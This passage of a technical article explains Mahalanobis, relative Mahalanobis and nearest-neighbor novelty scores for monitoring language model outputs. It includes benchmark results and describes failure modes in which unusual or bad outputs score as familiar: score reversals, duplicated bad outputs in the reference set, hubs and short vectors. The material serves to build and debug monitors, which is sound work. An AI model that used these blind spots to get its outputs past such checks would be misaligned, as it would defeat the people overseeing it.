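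The remaining directions don't all count equally. A large deviation u_i adds roughly u_i² · b_i/(1 + b_i) to the score. If the between-class variance in a direction is nine times the within-class variance, RMD keeps 90% of that direction's contribution to MD, but if the between-class variance is a tenth of the within-class variance, RMD keeps only 9%. When there are more classes than dimensions, as with ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, the K − 1 limit excludes no directions, but RMD still gives little weight to those in which the class means are close together.

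(The 120 informative directions in the CIFAR-100 experiment are a different set. They are the axes with the most variance within classes, whereas the surviving directions in RMD, at most 99 for 100 classes, depend on how the class means differ.)

### RMD as a test for new classes

*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) makes this selectivity easier to understand by comparing RMD with a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model of clusters that always leaves some probability that a new point belongs to an unseen cluster. When the classes are equally large, share a covariance matrix, have many examples each, and have means that are far apart compared with the spread within each class, RMD ranks examples almost exactly as the model's probability of a new cluster does. On two image benchmarks,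 the AUROCs of the two scores differed by at most 0.0001.

In this model, the mean of a new class comes from the same Gaussian as the means of the known classes. RMD is therefore suited to detecting new classes that differ from the known ones in the ways the known ones differ from each other. This assumption is sensible for a request with a new intent, but harder to justify for a garbled output, which belongs to no class and may be unusual in a way that does not distinguish the known classes from each other.

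RMD might therefore help with near-OOD data and hurt with far-OOD data. Linderman and colleagues report AUROCs for both on three image benchmarks.

| Familiar images | Near, MD | Near, RMD | Far, MD | Far, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.902 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.589 | 0.802 | 0.693 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0.926 |

RMD improves more on near-OOD images, but it does no worse than Mahalanobis distance on far-OOD ones. Images from a very different source evidently also deviate in the directions that separate the familiar classes. These results all come from image classifiers, so they don't show whether strange text does the same.

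Class-based RMD keeps MD's assumption that all classes share one covariance matrix. The covariance matrices of the ImageNet classes differ by more than sampling error can explain. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.800 to 0.810 when each class had its own variances and covariances were ignored, but fell to 0.707 when each class had its own full covariance matrix, probably because there were too many parameters to estimate.

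### Intent classification before and after fine-tuning

The only text task in the 2021 paper is CLINC150. Ren and colleagues scored the requests with both MD and RMD, and fine-tuning BERT on the intents greatly improved MD.

| Feature vectors | AUROC, MD | AUROC, RMD |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained BERT | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.979 | 0.976 |

RMD works far better than MD before fine-tuning and about as well afterwards. BERT is pretrained to fill in missing words, so its features contain a lot of information about wording and grammar that has little to do with intent. Both familiar and novel requests vary in wording and grammar, which adds noise to MD. RMD removes most of this noise by comparing requests only in the ways that intents differ.

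Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on labeled data deletes the disruptive features, leaving little for RMD to remove. Podolskiy and colleagues found tight clusters with fine-tuned RoBERTa, which suggests another reason. MD detects deviations in the many directions in which familiar requests hardly vary, while RMD discards much of that signal. RMD still reaches 0.976 with BERT, so the novel requests must also stand out in the directions that separate intents, perhaps by landing between clusters as P does.

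Image models mostly follow the same pattern. Janiak and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar data and measured the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, averaged over five sets of novel images. For a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the rate was 53.2% with MD and 39.8% with RMD. After the model was fine-tuned on ImageNet itself, the rate was 35.7% with MD and 37.6% with RMD.

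DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, is one exception. It had not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, yet its rate was 33.8% with MD and 41.4% with RMD. So a lack of fine-tuning is a reason to try RMD, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

A text generator is more like the pretrained BERT than the fine-tuned one, since nobody has trained it to sort its outputs into the user's categories. The gain with pretrained BERT, from 0.755 to 0.920, is therefore more relevant to generated text. But the requests in that test were not model outputs, and RMD used correct intent labels for every text in the reference set, which someone reviewing free-form outputs rarely has.

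RMD's performance may also depend less than MD's on when training stops. Ren and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify 250-letter DNA sequences into ten bacterial classes and used 60 other classes as novel data. MD's AUROC reached 0.662 early in training, then fell to 0.531 while the network's accuracy was still improving. RMD's AUROC rose along with accuracy and ended at 0.690.

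With a BERT-style model pretrained on DNA, MD peaked at 0.775, the highest value of all, early in fine-tuning but ended at 0.559, while RMD ended at 0.720. Knowing to stop at MD's peak would have required novel examples to test on.

### A background from a broad corpus

Class-based RMD is useless for a reference set without labels, because with one class it gives every text a score of zero. In their 2022 paper on summarization and translation, Ren and colleagues therefore fit the background Gaussian to different data. We can call this corpus-based RMD. It has the same form,

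RMD(z) = MD(z; μ, Σ) − MD(z; μ₀, Σ₀),

but μ and Σ now describe the whole reference set, and μ₀ and Σ₀ describe a much broader collection of text. They compute one score for the model's input and another for its output.

For inputs, the summarization background comes from C4, a large collection of English web pages, and the translation background comes from ParaCrawl, a collection of English and French sentence pairs from the web. Both tasks have as many background examples as reference examples.

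The reference Gaussian for outputs still describes human-written text, but the background Gaussian describes text that the model generates from the broad corpus, so nobody has to write reference summaries for thousands of web pages. Using generated text may also improve detection, since a model working on unfamiliar inputs is likely to make the kinds of mistakes that the score should detect.

If the two Gaussians have the same mean and the same axes, a deviation x along an axis with reference variance λ and background variance λ₀ adds

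x² (1/λ − 1/λ₀)

to the score. If the reference set varies as much as the web does in some direction, that direction cancels. If the web has four times the variance, RMD keeps three quarters of what MD would count. BBC articles might vary almost as much as web pages in topic, for example, but much less in style. An article with an unusual style would then score high and one on an unusual topic would not.

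Using a broad corpus as the background removes the K − 1 limit, since no direction has to cancel. The corpus then determines what counts as ordinary variation. On summarization and translation, corpus-based RMD usually beats plain MD.

More recent work applies the method to chat models, which have a decoder but no encoder. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) test it as one of 46 possible signs of hallucination. They average the hidden states over the generated tokens and fit the background distribution to part of C4.

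Each task has 1,000 training examples, while the hidden states of a model such as Llama-2-7B have 4,096 dimensions. The reference covariance matrix therefore cannot be inverted without some correction, however large the background corpus is.

Ren and colleagues suggest that a negative score indicates a relatively familiar text and a positive score indicates an OOD one. The sign is only a rough guide, because RMD leaves out the determinants in the Gaussian densities. A text is equally probable under both Gaussians when its RMD is log |Σ₀| − log |Σ|, which may be far from zero.

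Suppose the two Gaussians have the same mean and the background has twice the variance in each of 1,024 directions. Their densities are equal at an RMD of about 710. A typical familiar text has an MD of 1,024 and a background distance of 512, so its RMD is 512, which is positive even though the text is ordinary. Leaving out the determinants doesn't affect the ranking, and setting the threshold on held-out familiar texts avoids relying on zero as the cutoff.

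### When more distant text looks more familiar

A more serious problem arises if the background varies less than the reference set in some direction. In that direction, 1/λ − 1/λ₀ is negative, so the score falls as a text moves further away. For example, if the reference variance is 4, the background variance is 1 and both means are 0, a text at 10 scores 25 − 100 = −75. A text at the mean scores 0, so the text at 10 is rated more familiar even though it is five standard deviations from the reference mean.

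The same can happen in the two-class example. Without labels, the reference Gaussian has a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 10 and 1. The table shows the scores with two possible backgrounds, also centered on (0, 0).

| Point | Background variances 40 and 4 | Background variances 40 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| P = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Q = (3, 3) | 7.4 | −8.3 |
| R = (3, 10) | 75.7 | −99.3 |

R has by far the highest score with the first background, as it should, but by far the lowest with the second, which differs only in its vertical variance. P scores 0 with both backgrounds, as it did with the marginal Gaussian alone.

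Class-based RMD can't reverse in this way. Its background covariance is Σ + B, so the background varies at least as much as the classes do in every direction, and at worst a direction cancels. Corpus-based RMD has no such guarantee. Web pages are more varied than news articles in most respects, but they must be at least as varied in all d directions to rule out a reversal.

The output score may be more at risk, because it compares human-written reference texts with a background of model-written ones. If the model gives the same answer to many unfamiliar inputs, the background will vary much less than human writing in some directions.

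Sampling error can also create such directions. Suppose the two true covariance matrices are identical, the vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and each estimate comes from 10,000 texts, the number Ren and colleagues used for summarization. The estimated reference variance would still be about 2.6 times the estimated background variance in the direction where that ratio is largest.

A user can check for reversals before scoring anything. If the largest eigenvalue of Σ₀⁻¹Σ is above 1, the score falls without limit in at least one direction. Ranking the outputs by plain MD as well would catch a text like R, because its MD is high and doesn't depend on the background.

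### When RMD reduces to logistic regression

If the reference and background Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel and leave

RMD(z) = 2(μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z + constant.

This is a weighted sum of the features, the same form as logistic regression, a standard classifier for two groups. Ren and colleagues show the link using Bayes' rule. If reference and background texts are equally common, RMD is twice the log odds that a text came from the background. The weights can still differ, because logistic regression fits them directly to the two sets of texts, while RMD computes them from means and covariances.

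Corpus-based RMD is in effect a classifier trained to distinguish the reference set from the broad corpus. It works well if novel texts resemble the corpus more than the reference texts do. A text that resembles neither can get almost any score.

Suppose, in one dimension, that the reference mean is 0, the background mean is 4 and both variances are 1. The RMD of a text at x is then x² − (x − 4)², or 8x − 16. A text at the reference mean scores −16 and one at the background mean scores 16. But a text at −10, ten standard deviations from the reference mean on the side away from the background, scores −96.

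RMD is more flexible than logistic regression because it estimates the two covariance matrices separately. If the background varies more than the reference set in every direction, the squared terms dominate at large distances, so a text far enough away in any direction gets a high score. In the one-dimensional example, increasing the background variance from 1 to 4 would change the score at −10 from −96 to 100 − 49 = 51. The score at the reference mean would then be −4.

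## Nearest-neighbor distance

Both Mahalanobis distances reduce the reference set to means and covariance matrices. The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) distance keeps the reference vectors themselves and measures how far a new text's vector lies from the closest ones. The idea is old in anomaly detection, but Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, were the first to show that it works well on the features of deep image classifiers. They turned to it after a statistical test showed that the feature vectors within each class weren't Gaussian. *Rainproof* (2022) describes a similar problem in text generation, where the vectors of a translation model's inputs form several clusters but the usual detector fits a single Gaussian to all of them.

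### Computing the distance

The first two steps use only the reference set.

1. Compute the feature vector of every reference example and divide it by its length. This is unit normalization.
2. Store all n normalized vectors.
3. Normalize the vector of the new example in the same way to get z.
4. Compute the straight-line distance from z to every stored vector.
5. Sort these distances. The k-th smallest, r_k(z), is the novelty score.

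The method needs no labels, no class means and no matrix inversion. (To set a threshold by scoring texts that are already in the store, skip each text's own entry, since its distance is 0.)

On image classifiers, kNN did better on average than class-conditional Mahalanobis distance (MD). With the same network and CIFAR-10 as the familiar images, FPR95 averaged 29.2% for kNN and 37.9% for MD over five sets of novel images. MD had the lower rate on three of the five sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0% for kNN). On the other two, MD accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the novel images as familiar, while kNN accepted 18.5% and 47.8%. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the averages were 54.7% for kNN and 87.4% for MD.

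### Why a distance to neighbors estimates density

Suppose the n reference vectors come from a distribution with density p. A small ball of radius r around z has a volume of c_d · r^d, where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. It should therefore contain about n · p(z) · c_d · r^d reference vectors. At r = r_k(z) it contains k of them, which gives the estimate

p̂(z) = k / (n · c_d · r_k(z)^d).

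Since k, n and c_d are the same for every text, a larger r_k always means a lower estimated density. The estimate assumes that density is roughly constant within the ball, so the reference set must be dense enough for the k-th neighbor to be close. The familiar texts don't need to form an ellipsoid, or even a single group.

Unit-normalized vectors lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer, so the exponent becomes d − 1. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as an ideal classifier that uses these estimated densities. The proof assumes that novel examples are equally likely to fall anywhere outside the dense region, an assumption that real novel text is unlikely to satisfy.

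The density estimates are poor in high dimensions. One term in the bound on their error is (k/n)^(1/(d−1)). With k = 10 and n = 100,000, this term is 0.01 for d = 3 but 0.988 for d = 768, so even a hundred thousand texts barely reduce it. The high dimension also makes the estimates very sensitive to r_k, the distance to the k-th neighbor. With d = 768, increasing r_k by 1% lowers the estimated density by a factor of about 2,000. Using r_k only for ranking is safer than converting it into a probability.

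### The two-class example, with and without normalization

To compute kNN distances in the two-class example, we need individual reference points. We place four points around each class mean, √2 to the left, √2 to the right, √2 above and √2 below. This gives each class a variance of 1 in both dimensions, as before. The table uses k = 1.

| Point | MD | kNN, not normalized | kNN, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
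| Class mean (3, 0) | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| P = (0, 0) | 9 | 1.59 | undefined |
| S = (6, 0) | 9 | 1.59 | 0 |
| Q = (3, 3) | 9 | 1.59 | 0.34 |
| R = (3, 10) | 100 | 8.59 | 0.81 |
| (0.5, 0) | 6.25 | 1.09 | 0 |

Without normalization, kNN gives P, S and Q the same score, as MD does, and ranks R far above them, and it needs no class labels. A single marginal Gaussian gave P the lowest possible score, and the class-based relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) ranked R no higher than a class mean. Because the reference set is sparse and has no point at the class mean, kNN gives the mean a score of 1.41, higher than the 1.09 it gives the point (0.5, 0) between the classes.

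With normalization, the point (0.5, 0) scores 0 because it has exactly the same direction as familiar points, even though it lies 2.5 standard deviations from the nearer class mean. S scores 0 for the same reason. P has no direction, so its score is undefined.

Normalization loses less information if the classes don't lie in opposite directions. After fine-tuning on intents, RoBERTa's clusters lie at nearly right angles to one another. A text halfway between two such clusters is 45 degrees from each, a normalized distance of 0.77, so it still stands out. Normalization then hides only texts whose vectors point in a familiar direction but are unusually short or long.

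Sun and colleagues found normalization essential despite this drawback. On ImageNet, it lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Familiar images had longer feature vectors than novel ones, and long vectors tend to be far apart even when they point in similar directions, so without normalization many familiar images were far from their nearest neighbors. This pattern was found in image classifiers and may not hold for generated text, but comparing the lengths of some text vectors would show whether it does.

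Once the vectors have length 1, it makes no difference whether one uses Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. For two unit vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v),

so the neighbor with the smallest distance is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. The k-th neighbor is the same text under both, and so is the ranking of new texts.

### Every direction counts equally

kNN doesn't use a covariance matrix, so it doesn't scale each direction by its variance. The positions of the reference texts partly compensate for this. If familiar texts spread widely along one axis, a new text far out on that axis will still have neighbors nearby, while a text equally far out on a narrow axis won't. This works well in two dimensions, but in a thousand dimensions there are too few texts to fill the space.

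Suppose 1,024 directions have a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 0.01. A novel text deviates from the mean by 1 in the low-variance direction and is typical in the others. This adds 100 to its MD, which varies by about 45 among familiar texts, so MD detects it fairly well. It adds only about 1 to the text's squared straight-line distances, which are around 2,000, so kNN misses it.

Directions with little variance matter in practice. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how a model's hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Inputs that trigger misbehavior stood out most clearly in dimensions that hardly vary on clean inputs, so the method divides each dimension by its standard deviation. On intent classification, Podolskiy and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance and all its variants beat Euclidean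 distance by a wide margin.

Weighting all directions equally helps when the useful differences lie in the directions with the most variance, as they did for similar photograph collections, because the many low-variance directions then add little noise. But kNN still counts dimensions that may be irrelevant. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) compares ways to detect questions that fall outside a knowledge base. At best, kNN in all 768 dimensions matched the accuracy of methods that kept a few selected components, and it did so on only some of the datasets.

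A user can also combine the two approaches by multiplying every vector by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which gives every direction a variance of 1, and then running a kNN search. This method uses MD's weights without assuming a Gaussian shape, but it has the same problem as MD with very small variances, which are hard to estimate.

### Choosing k and the texts to store

A small k makes the score depend on a few reference texts, any of which might be a mistake, while a large k averages over a wider region and can blur small groups. With k = 2 in the unnormalized example, P still scores 1.59 because it has one close neighbor in each class, but the scores of Q and S rise to 3.32.

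The score becomes misleading when k exceeds the number of reference texts in a class. Each class in the example has four. The class mean (3, 0) scores 1.41 for k = 4, but 4.59 for k = 5, because its fifth neighbor belongs to the other class. P, which lies between the classes, scores only 3.32 for k = 5, so it appears more familiar than the center of a class.

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) found this limit on k with real text. They used messages on 20 topics from online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups) as the familiar data and computed kNN distances on RoBERTa's features. After fine-tuning, k = 1 worked best, and results stayed strong until k reached the class size of 400 to 600 messages. Before fine-tuning, the messages formed one cluster instead of 20, and a large k did not weaken the results in this way. k can also be too large for a rare kind of legitimate text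 if the store holds fewer than k examples of it.

For images, Sun and colleagues chose much larger values of k, using 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 images per class. When they kept a random 1% of ImageNet, the best k fell to 10. This fits the density formula, in which k and n appear only as the ratio k/n. The smaller reference set worked just as well, with an average FPR95 of 54.3% against 54.7% for the full set. Random subsampling is riskier for a reference set with many rare kinds of text, since it may remove some of them.

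Some researchers average the distances to all k nearest neighbors instead of using only the k-th. Sun and colleagues found that both versions performed about equally well on images. *Mitigating Manifold Departure* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average to check whether a method for reducing hallucinations in a model that describes images pushes the model's hidden states away from those of normal generation. With averaging, distance and cosine similarity are no longer exactly equivalent, because the average distance and the average cosine similarity can rank two texts differently.

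Anomalous texts in the reference set can harm kNN detection more than a poor choice of k. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested kNN on 4,969 text messages and left the 144 spam messages in the reference set. With OpenAI's largest embedding model, the AUROC was 0.17, so spam usually scored as less novel than ordinary messages. The spam messages formed tight clusters, and their nearest neighbors were other spam messages. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) used the same collection but included only legitimate messages in the reference set. With the same embedding model, the average AUROC over ten detectors, including kNN, was 0.65.

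A reference set made of unreviewed model outputs carries the same risk. If the model often produces the same bad output, each copy will have many close neighbors and get a low novelty score. Raising k above the number of copies would help, but removing the duplicates is more reliable.

### Concentrated distances and hubs

In many dimensions, distances between random points become nearly equal. For two points from a d-dimensional Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every dimension, the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The standard deviation of the distance itself falls from about 52% of the mean in two dimensions to about 2% in 1,024 dimensions, where the nearest of 10,000 reference points is only about 7% closer than an average one.

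Detection is still possible, because a small difference in distance is useful if familiar texts vary even less. However, the dilution that affects MD also affects kNN. For novel texts that lie 3 standard deviations out in one of 1,024 directions, kNN's AUROC with 10,000 reference points would be about 0.55, compared with 0.56 for MD.

Real text vectors are a less extreme case because their dimensions are strongly correlated, so the vectors effectively vary in far fewer dimensions. Cao and colleagues warn that distances discriminate less well in high dimensions, but kNN was one of the most robust of the eight detectors they ran with default settings.

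High dimensions also produce hubs, which are reference texts that appear among the nearest neighbors of many other texts. A point near the center of the data is slightly closer to the other points on average, and when all distances are nearly equal, that small difference is enough to make it a hub. In the same 1,024-dimensional Gaussian, a reference point whose squared distance from the center is two standard deviations below average will be the nearest neighbor of a new text more than a hundred times as often as a point at the average distance.

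A few stored texts, called hubs, can be near neighbors of many others and so determine most of the scores. A user can count how often each stored text appears as a neighbor and read the most frequent ones, since a bad text among them would make many others look familiar. Using more neighbors per score (a larger k) reduces the influence of any single hub.

Unit normalization removes differences in length, but it doesn't prevent hubs if all vectors point in roughly the same direction. Using pretrained RoBERTa, Uppaal and colleagues found that the class means of 20 Newsgroups were only about 1.5 degrees apart and that a typical message was about 4 degrees from its class mean. The normalized vectors therefore still form a small cloud with a center. Subtracting the overall mean before normalizing would spread the directions out.

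### Comparing a text with its neighborhood

A single threshold on r_k treats tight and loose groups alike. Suppose stock replies in the reference set lie 0.1 from their nearest neighbors, while poems lie 2 from theirs. An odd reply at a distance of 1 from the nearest stock reply gets half the score of an ordinary poem.

The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a text with the density around its neighbors. A simplified version divides the text's kNN distance by the average kNN distance of its k neighbors. The odd reply then scores about 10 and the poem about 1. The full version also smooths the distances so very close pairs don't produce extreme ratios.

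LOF has done worse than plain kNN in most of the available comparisons. LOF is a ratio that depends on two density estimates instead of one, so it is noisier. On CIFAR-10, with a network trained to pull images of the same class together, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.1% for LOF and 11.1% for kNN. On a collection of emails containing about 4% spam, Cao and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.40 for LOF and 0.83 for kNN, using OpenAI's largest embedding model. On the spam text messages, LOF had a higher AUROC than kNN (0.47 against 0.17) but was still below chance.

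### Text classification with pretrained and fine-tuned encoders

Uppaal and colleagues compared kNN with class-conditional MD on pretrained RoBERTa, before and after fine-tuning it to classify the familiar texts. They used nine pairs of familiar and novel data, and the table shows the AUROC for four of them. RTE contains pairs of sentences from news and Wikipedia, while IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews. In the last row, the familiar and novel texts come from different topics on one news site.

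| Familiar and novel texts | Pretrained, kNN | Pretrained, MD | Fine-tuned, kNN | Fine-tuned, MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| 20 Newsgroups, IMDB | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.951 | 0.961 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 0.967 | 0.996 | 0.865 | 0.893 |
| News topics, other news topics | 0.816 | 0.550 | 0.925 | 0.877 |

MD was at least as good as kNN on all eight pairs from different datasets, with or without fine-tuning. kNN did better only when both groups came from the same news site, and its advantage was large on pretrained features, where MD was close to chance.

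The different weights probably explain this. A text from another dataset differs in format and style, and even small differences in narrow directions add up in MD. News articles on different topics share their format and style, so the narrow directions contribute mostly noise. Ren and colleagues designed RMD for this situation, but Uppaal and colleagues didn't test RMD. After fine-tuning, kNN's advantage on the news topics depended on the measure, and its FPR95 was nearly the same as MD's (46.5% versus 46.7%).

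The near-perfect results on pretrained features don't hold for every encoder and dataset. In *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models*, Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons (2023) used BERT, with news on politics and entertainment as the familiar texts and IMDB reviews as the novel ones. On pretrained features, the AUROC was 0.680 for kNN and 0.799 for MD. Fine-tuning raised these to 0.771 and 0.814. MD again outperformed kNN on text from a plainly different source, but with MD, 70% of the reviews still passed as familiar before fine-tuning and 85% after.

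kNN has detected harmful text better than MD. *Trust The Typical* (2026) applies both scores to text embeddings on a set of toxicity benchmarks, where kNN had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84 and MD had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73. But at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar texts, both accepted more than 80% of the toxic ones, so neither could serve as a filter on its own.

The choice of embedding can matter more than the choice of distance. Xiao and Fan combined ten detectors with 33 embeddings and found that neural networks trained to detect anomalies did no better than simple methods such as kNN. But on the text messages, the average AUROC over all ten detectors ranged from 0.40 with GloVe, an early set of word vectors, to 0.91 with a version of LLaMA-2 adapted for embeddings. Using that model's last token instead of the average over all tokens accounted for 0.12 of this 0.51 difference.

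### Memory, speed and updating

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have 4,096 feature dimensions. The table shows the storage each score needs at that size, using 32-bit numbers, and the approximate number of multiplications to score one text. The table leaves out the means, which take only 16 kilobytes each.

| Score | Memory | Multiplications per text |
|---|---|---|
| MD, one covariance matrix | 67 MB | 17 million |
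| RMD, two covariance matrices | 134 MB | 34 million |
| kNN, 4,096 stored texts | 67 MB | 17 million |
| kNN, 100,000 stored texts | 1.6 GB | 410 million |

kNN costs the same as MD when the number of stored texts equals the number of dimensions, and its cost grows in proportion to the store. Even with 100,000 texts, however, the search takes less than a tenth of the multiplications that a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token. Computing the feature vectors is therefore usually the larger expense, and all three scores need them.

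Sun and colleagues timed kNN and MD on ImageNet. Computing only the classifier's confidence took 7.04 milliseconds per image. Adding a kNN search through the full training set raised this to 10.31 milliseconds, while searching only 1% of the set added no measurable time. MD took 35.83 milliseconds, probably in part because it compared each image with 1,000 classes. For much larger stores of vectors, approximate search avoids comparing a text with every vector, but it may occasionally miss a true neighbor.

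The largest practical difference is in updating. When an expert reads a high-scoring output and finds it harmless, a kNN user can add its vector to the store, which takes 16 kilobytes and no recalculation. Similar outputs immediately get lower scores if k = 1, but with k = 50 this takes about 50 such examples. Removing a text that turns out to be bad is just as easy.

MD can also be updated without starting over. Adding one text changes the mean and the covariance matrix, and a standard formula updates the matrix's inverse in about as many operations as scoring a few texts. One text among 100,000 usually has almost no effect on the scores, but a few texts far out in a direction in which the reference set hardly varied can substantially raise the variance in that direction. This may be why 20 Swahili conversations were enough to stop most of the false alarms in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

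Adding reference texts requires more care with RMD, because the background may have to change too. In the class-based version, every new reference text should also be included when fitting the background Gaussian. In the corpus-based version, the background can stay the same, but adding varied texts may give the reference set more variance than the background in some directions, which would reverse the score in those directions.

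## When the Gaussian assumption fails, and the repairs

Both Mahalanobis distances assume that familiar texts form one or more Gaussian clusters of the same shape, and that the reference set is large enough to estimate that shape. Real feature vectors break these assumptions in several ways. Some failures rank texts in the wrong order, others mainly make the threshold inaccurate, and a repair for one can make another worse. Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, but a user can run the same tests on familiar texts if some of them were held out when fitting the score.

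### Vectors of unequal length

In a high-dimensional Gaussian, distance from the mean varies little. With 1,024 dimensions, familiar texts have an average Mahalanobis distance (MD) of 1,024, and 95% of them score below about 1,100. Since MD is a squared distance, a familiar text whose deviation from the mean is only 5% longer than typical scores 1,129, which exceeds the 95% cut-off even if the direction of the deviation is ordinary.

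Heavy tails can therefore make MD much worse at detecting novel text. If the lengths of these deviations vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 10%, the standard deviation of the scores rises from 45 to about 210. MD then detects a shift of 0.3 standard deviations in every direction with an AUROC of only 0.62, compared with 0.92 if the texts are exactly Gaussian. Raising the threshold would restore the intended rate of false alarms, but the scores of shifted and unshifted texts would still overlap.

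A simple test is to divide the standard deviation of MD by its mean on held-out familiar texts. Under a Gaussian, this ratio would be √(2/d), which is 4.4% for 1,024 dimensions. In the example above, it is about 20%.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this kind of variation in several widely used image classifiers. For one of them, SwinV2, they sampled vectors from the fitted class Gaussians and compared their lengths with those of real feature vectors. The real lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than the sampled lengths, which hardly varied within a class.

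They also made quantile-quantile (QQ) plots, which compare the sorted values along one direction with those expected from a Gaussian. Gaussian data gives a straight line. For SwinV2 and a second model, DeiT3, the ends of the plots bent away from the line, which means extreme values were more common than in a Gaussian.

SwinV2's MD also correlated with the length of the feature vector, for both familiar and novel images. Müller and Hein tested this by multiplying the vectors of novel images by a constant. MD detected every novel image when they doubled the vectors' lengths, but none when they halved them or shrank them to zero.

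A vector of zeros can look familiar because of the number of dimensions. Small deviations in 1,024 directions add up, so a typical member of a class lies about 32 standard deviations from its own class mean. A vector of zeros has none of this scatter, so it passes as familiar if any class mean lies within about 33 standard deviations of the origin. MD only flags distances that are too large, although under a Gaussian just 5% of familiar texts would have a squared distance below about 950. Flagging unusually low scores as well might catch some of these cases.

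Simple artificial images, such as a single flat color, tend to produce short vectors. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with such images and counted a test as failed if at least 10% of its images passed as familiar. Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests with one model, 10 with SwinV2 and 14 with a third model.

### Unit normalization on 44 image models

Their repair is to normalize each vector to unit length before computing the means and the covariance matrix, and to do the same to each new vector. With this change, MD passed all 17 tests on all three models. The table shows the FPR95 when the novel images are photographs and the familiar data is ImageNet. The first row averages over five sets of novel images, and the second over the two sets most similar to ImageNet.

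| Models | MD | MD, normalized | RMD | RMD, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 44, five novel sets | 42.5% | 34.9% | 41.8% | 38.9% |
| All 44, two near-OOD sets | 62.5% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 53.3% |
| SwinV2, five novel sets | 41.6% | 26.7% | 36.9% | 30.6% |
| ViT-B "augreg", five novel sets | 25.7% | 28.3% | 30.8% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-101, five novel sets | 45.9% | 43.5% | 55.6% | 66.8% |

Normalization improved MD for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions are vision transformers trained with augreg, a tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Their vectors already had roughly the lengths expected under a Gaussian, so normalization had little to correct.

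Another model started from the same pretrained network as the augreg model in the table but was fine-tuned differently. It classified images slightly more accurately (85.1% against 84.5%), yet its FPR95 with plain MD was 54.2%, about twice the augreg model's. Normalization lowered this to 38.2%. Accuracy on the original task is therefore a poor guide to whether the features suit MD.

Normalization helped relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) less than MD on average, and made it clearly worse with three ResNets. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that class-based RMD subtracts a background distance that also grows with the length of the deviation, which already cancels part of the length's effect. RMD was slightly better than MD on average without normalization, but with it MD was better overall and about equal on the near-OOD images, which RMD was designed for.

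Corpus-based RMD may offer no such protection. Suppose again that the background has twice the variance of the reference set in each of 1,024 directions. Familiar texts then have a typical RMD of 512, with a standard deviation of about 23. A deviation 5% longer than typical adds 52 to the RMD, or 2.3 standard deviations. It raises MD by the same number of standard deviations.

Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalization adjustable by replacing z with z/‖z‖^β, where β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged and β = 1 gives it unit length. The best β differed widely between image models and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length instead of removing them. They chose β from familiar images alone, using two measures of the shape of the feature space. Over 12 models, the average false positive rate for MD was 37.2% with no normalization, 36.0% with unit normalization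 and 35.3% with the chosen β. The extra average gain is small, but on one model unit normalization raised the rate from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8%.

All of this evidence comes from image models. For text, Podolskiy and colleagues found that the class means of fine-tuned RoBERTa have nearly the same length, which suggests that normalization would change less there. An averaged vector from a text generator differs because it gets shorter when the token vectors point in different directions. Plotting vector length against MD for held-out texts would show whether the two are related.

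### Classes with different spreads

MD also assumes that every class has the same covariance matrix. In many dimensions, even a small difference in covariance can make the scores misleading. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 0.9 and 1.1 in each of 1,024 directions, so that the pooled variance is 1. The average MD is then 922 for members of the narrow class and 1,126 for members of the broad class. A threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar texts lies at about 1,190, and nearly every false alarm comes from the broad class. A novel text close to the narrow class has to deviate much more than one close to the broad class to exceed this threshold.

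To measure how unequal the classes are, Müller and Hein compare each class's covariance matrix Σ_c with the shared matrix Σ. They compute

A = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ_c − Σ) Σ^(−1/2)

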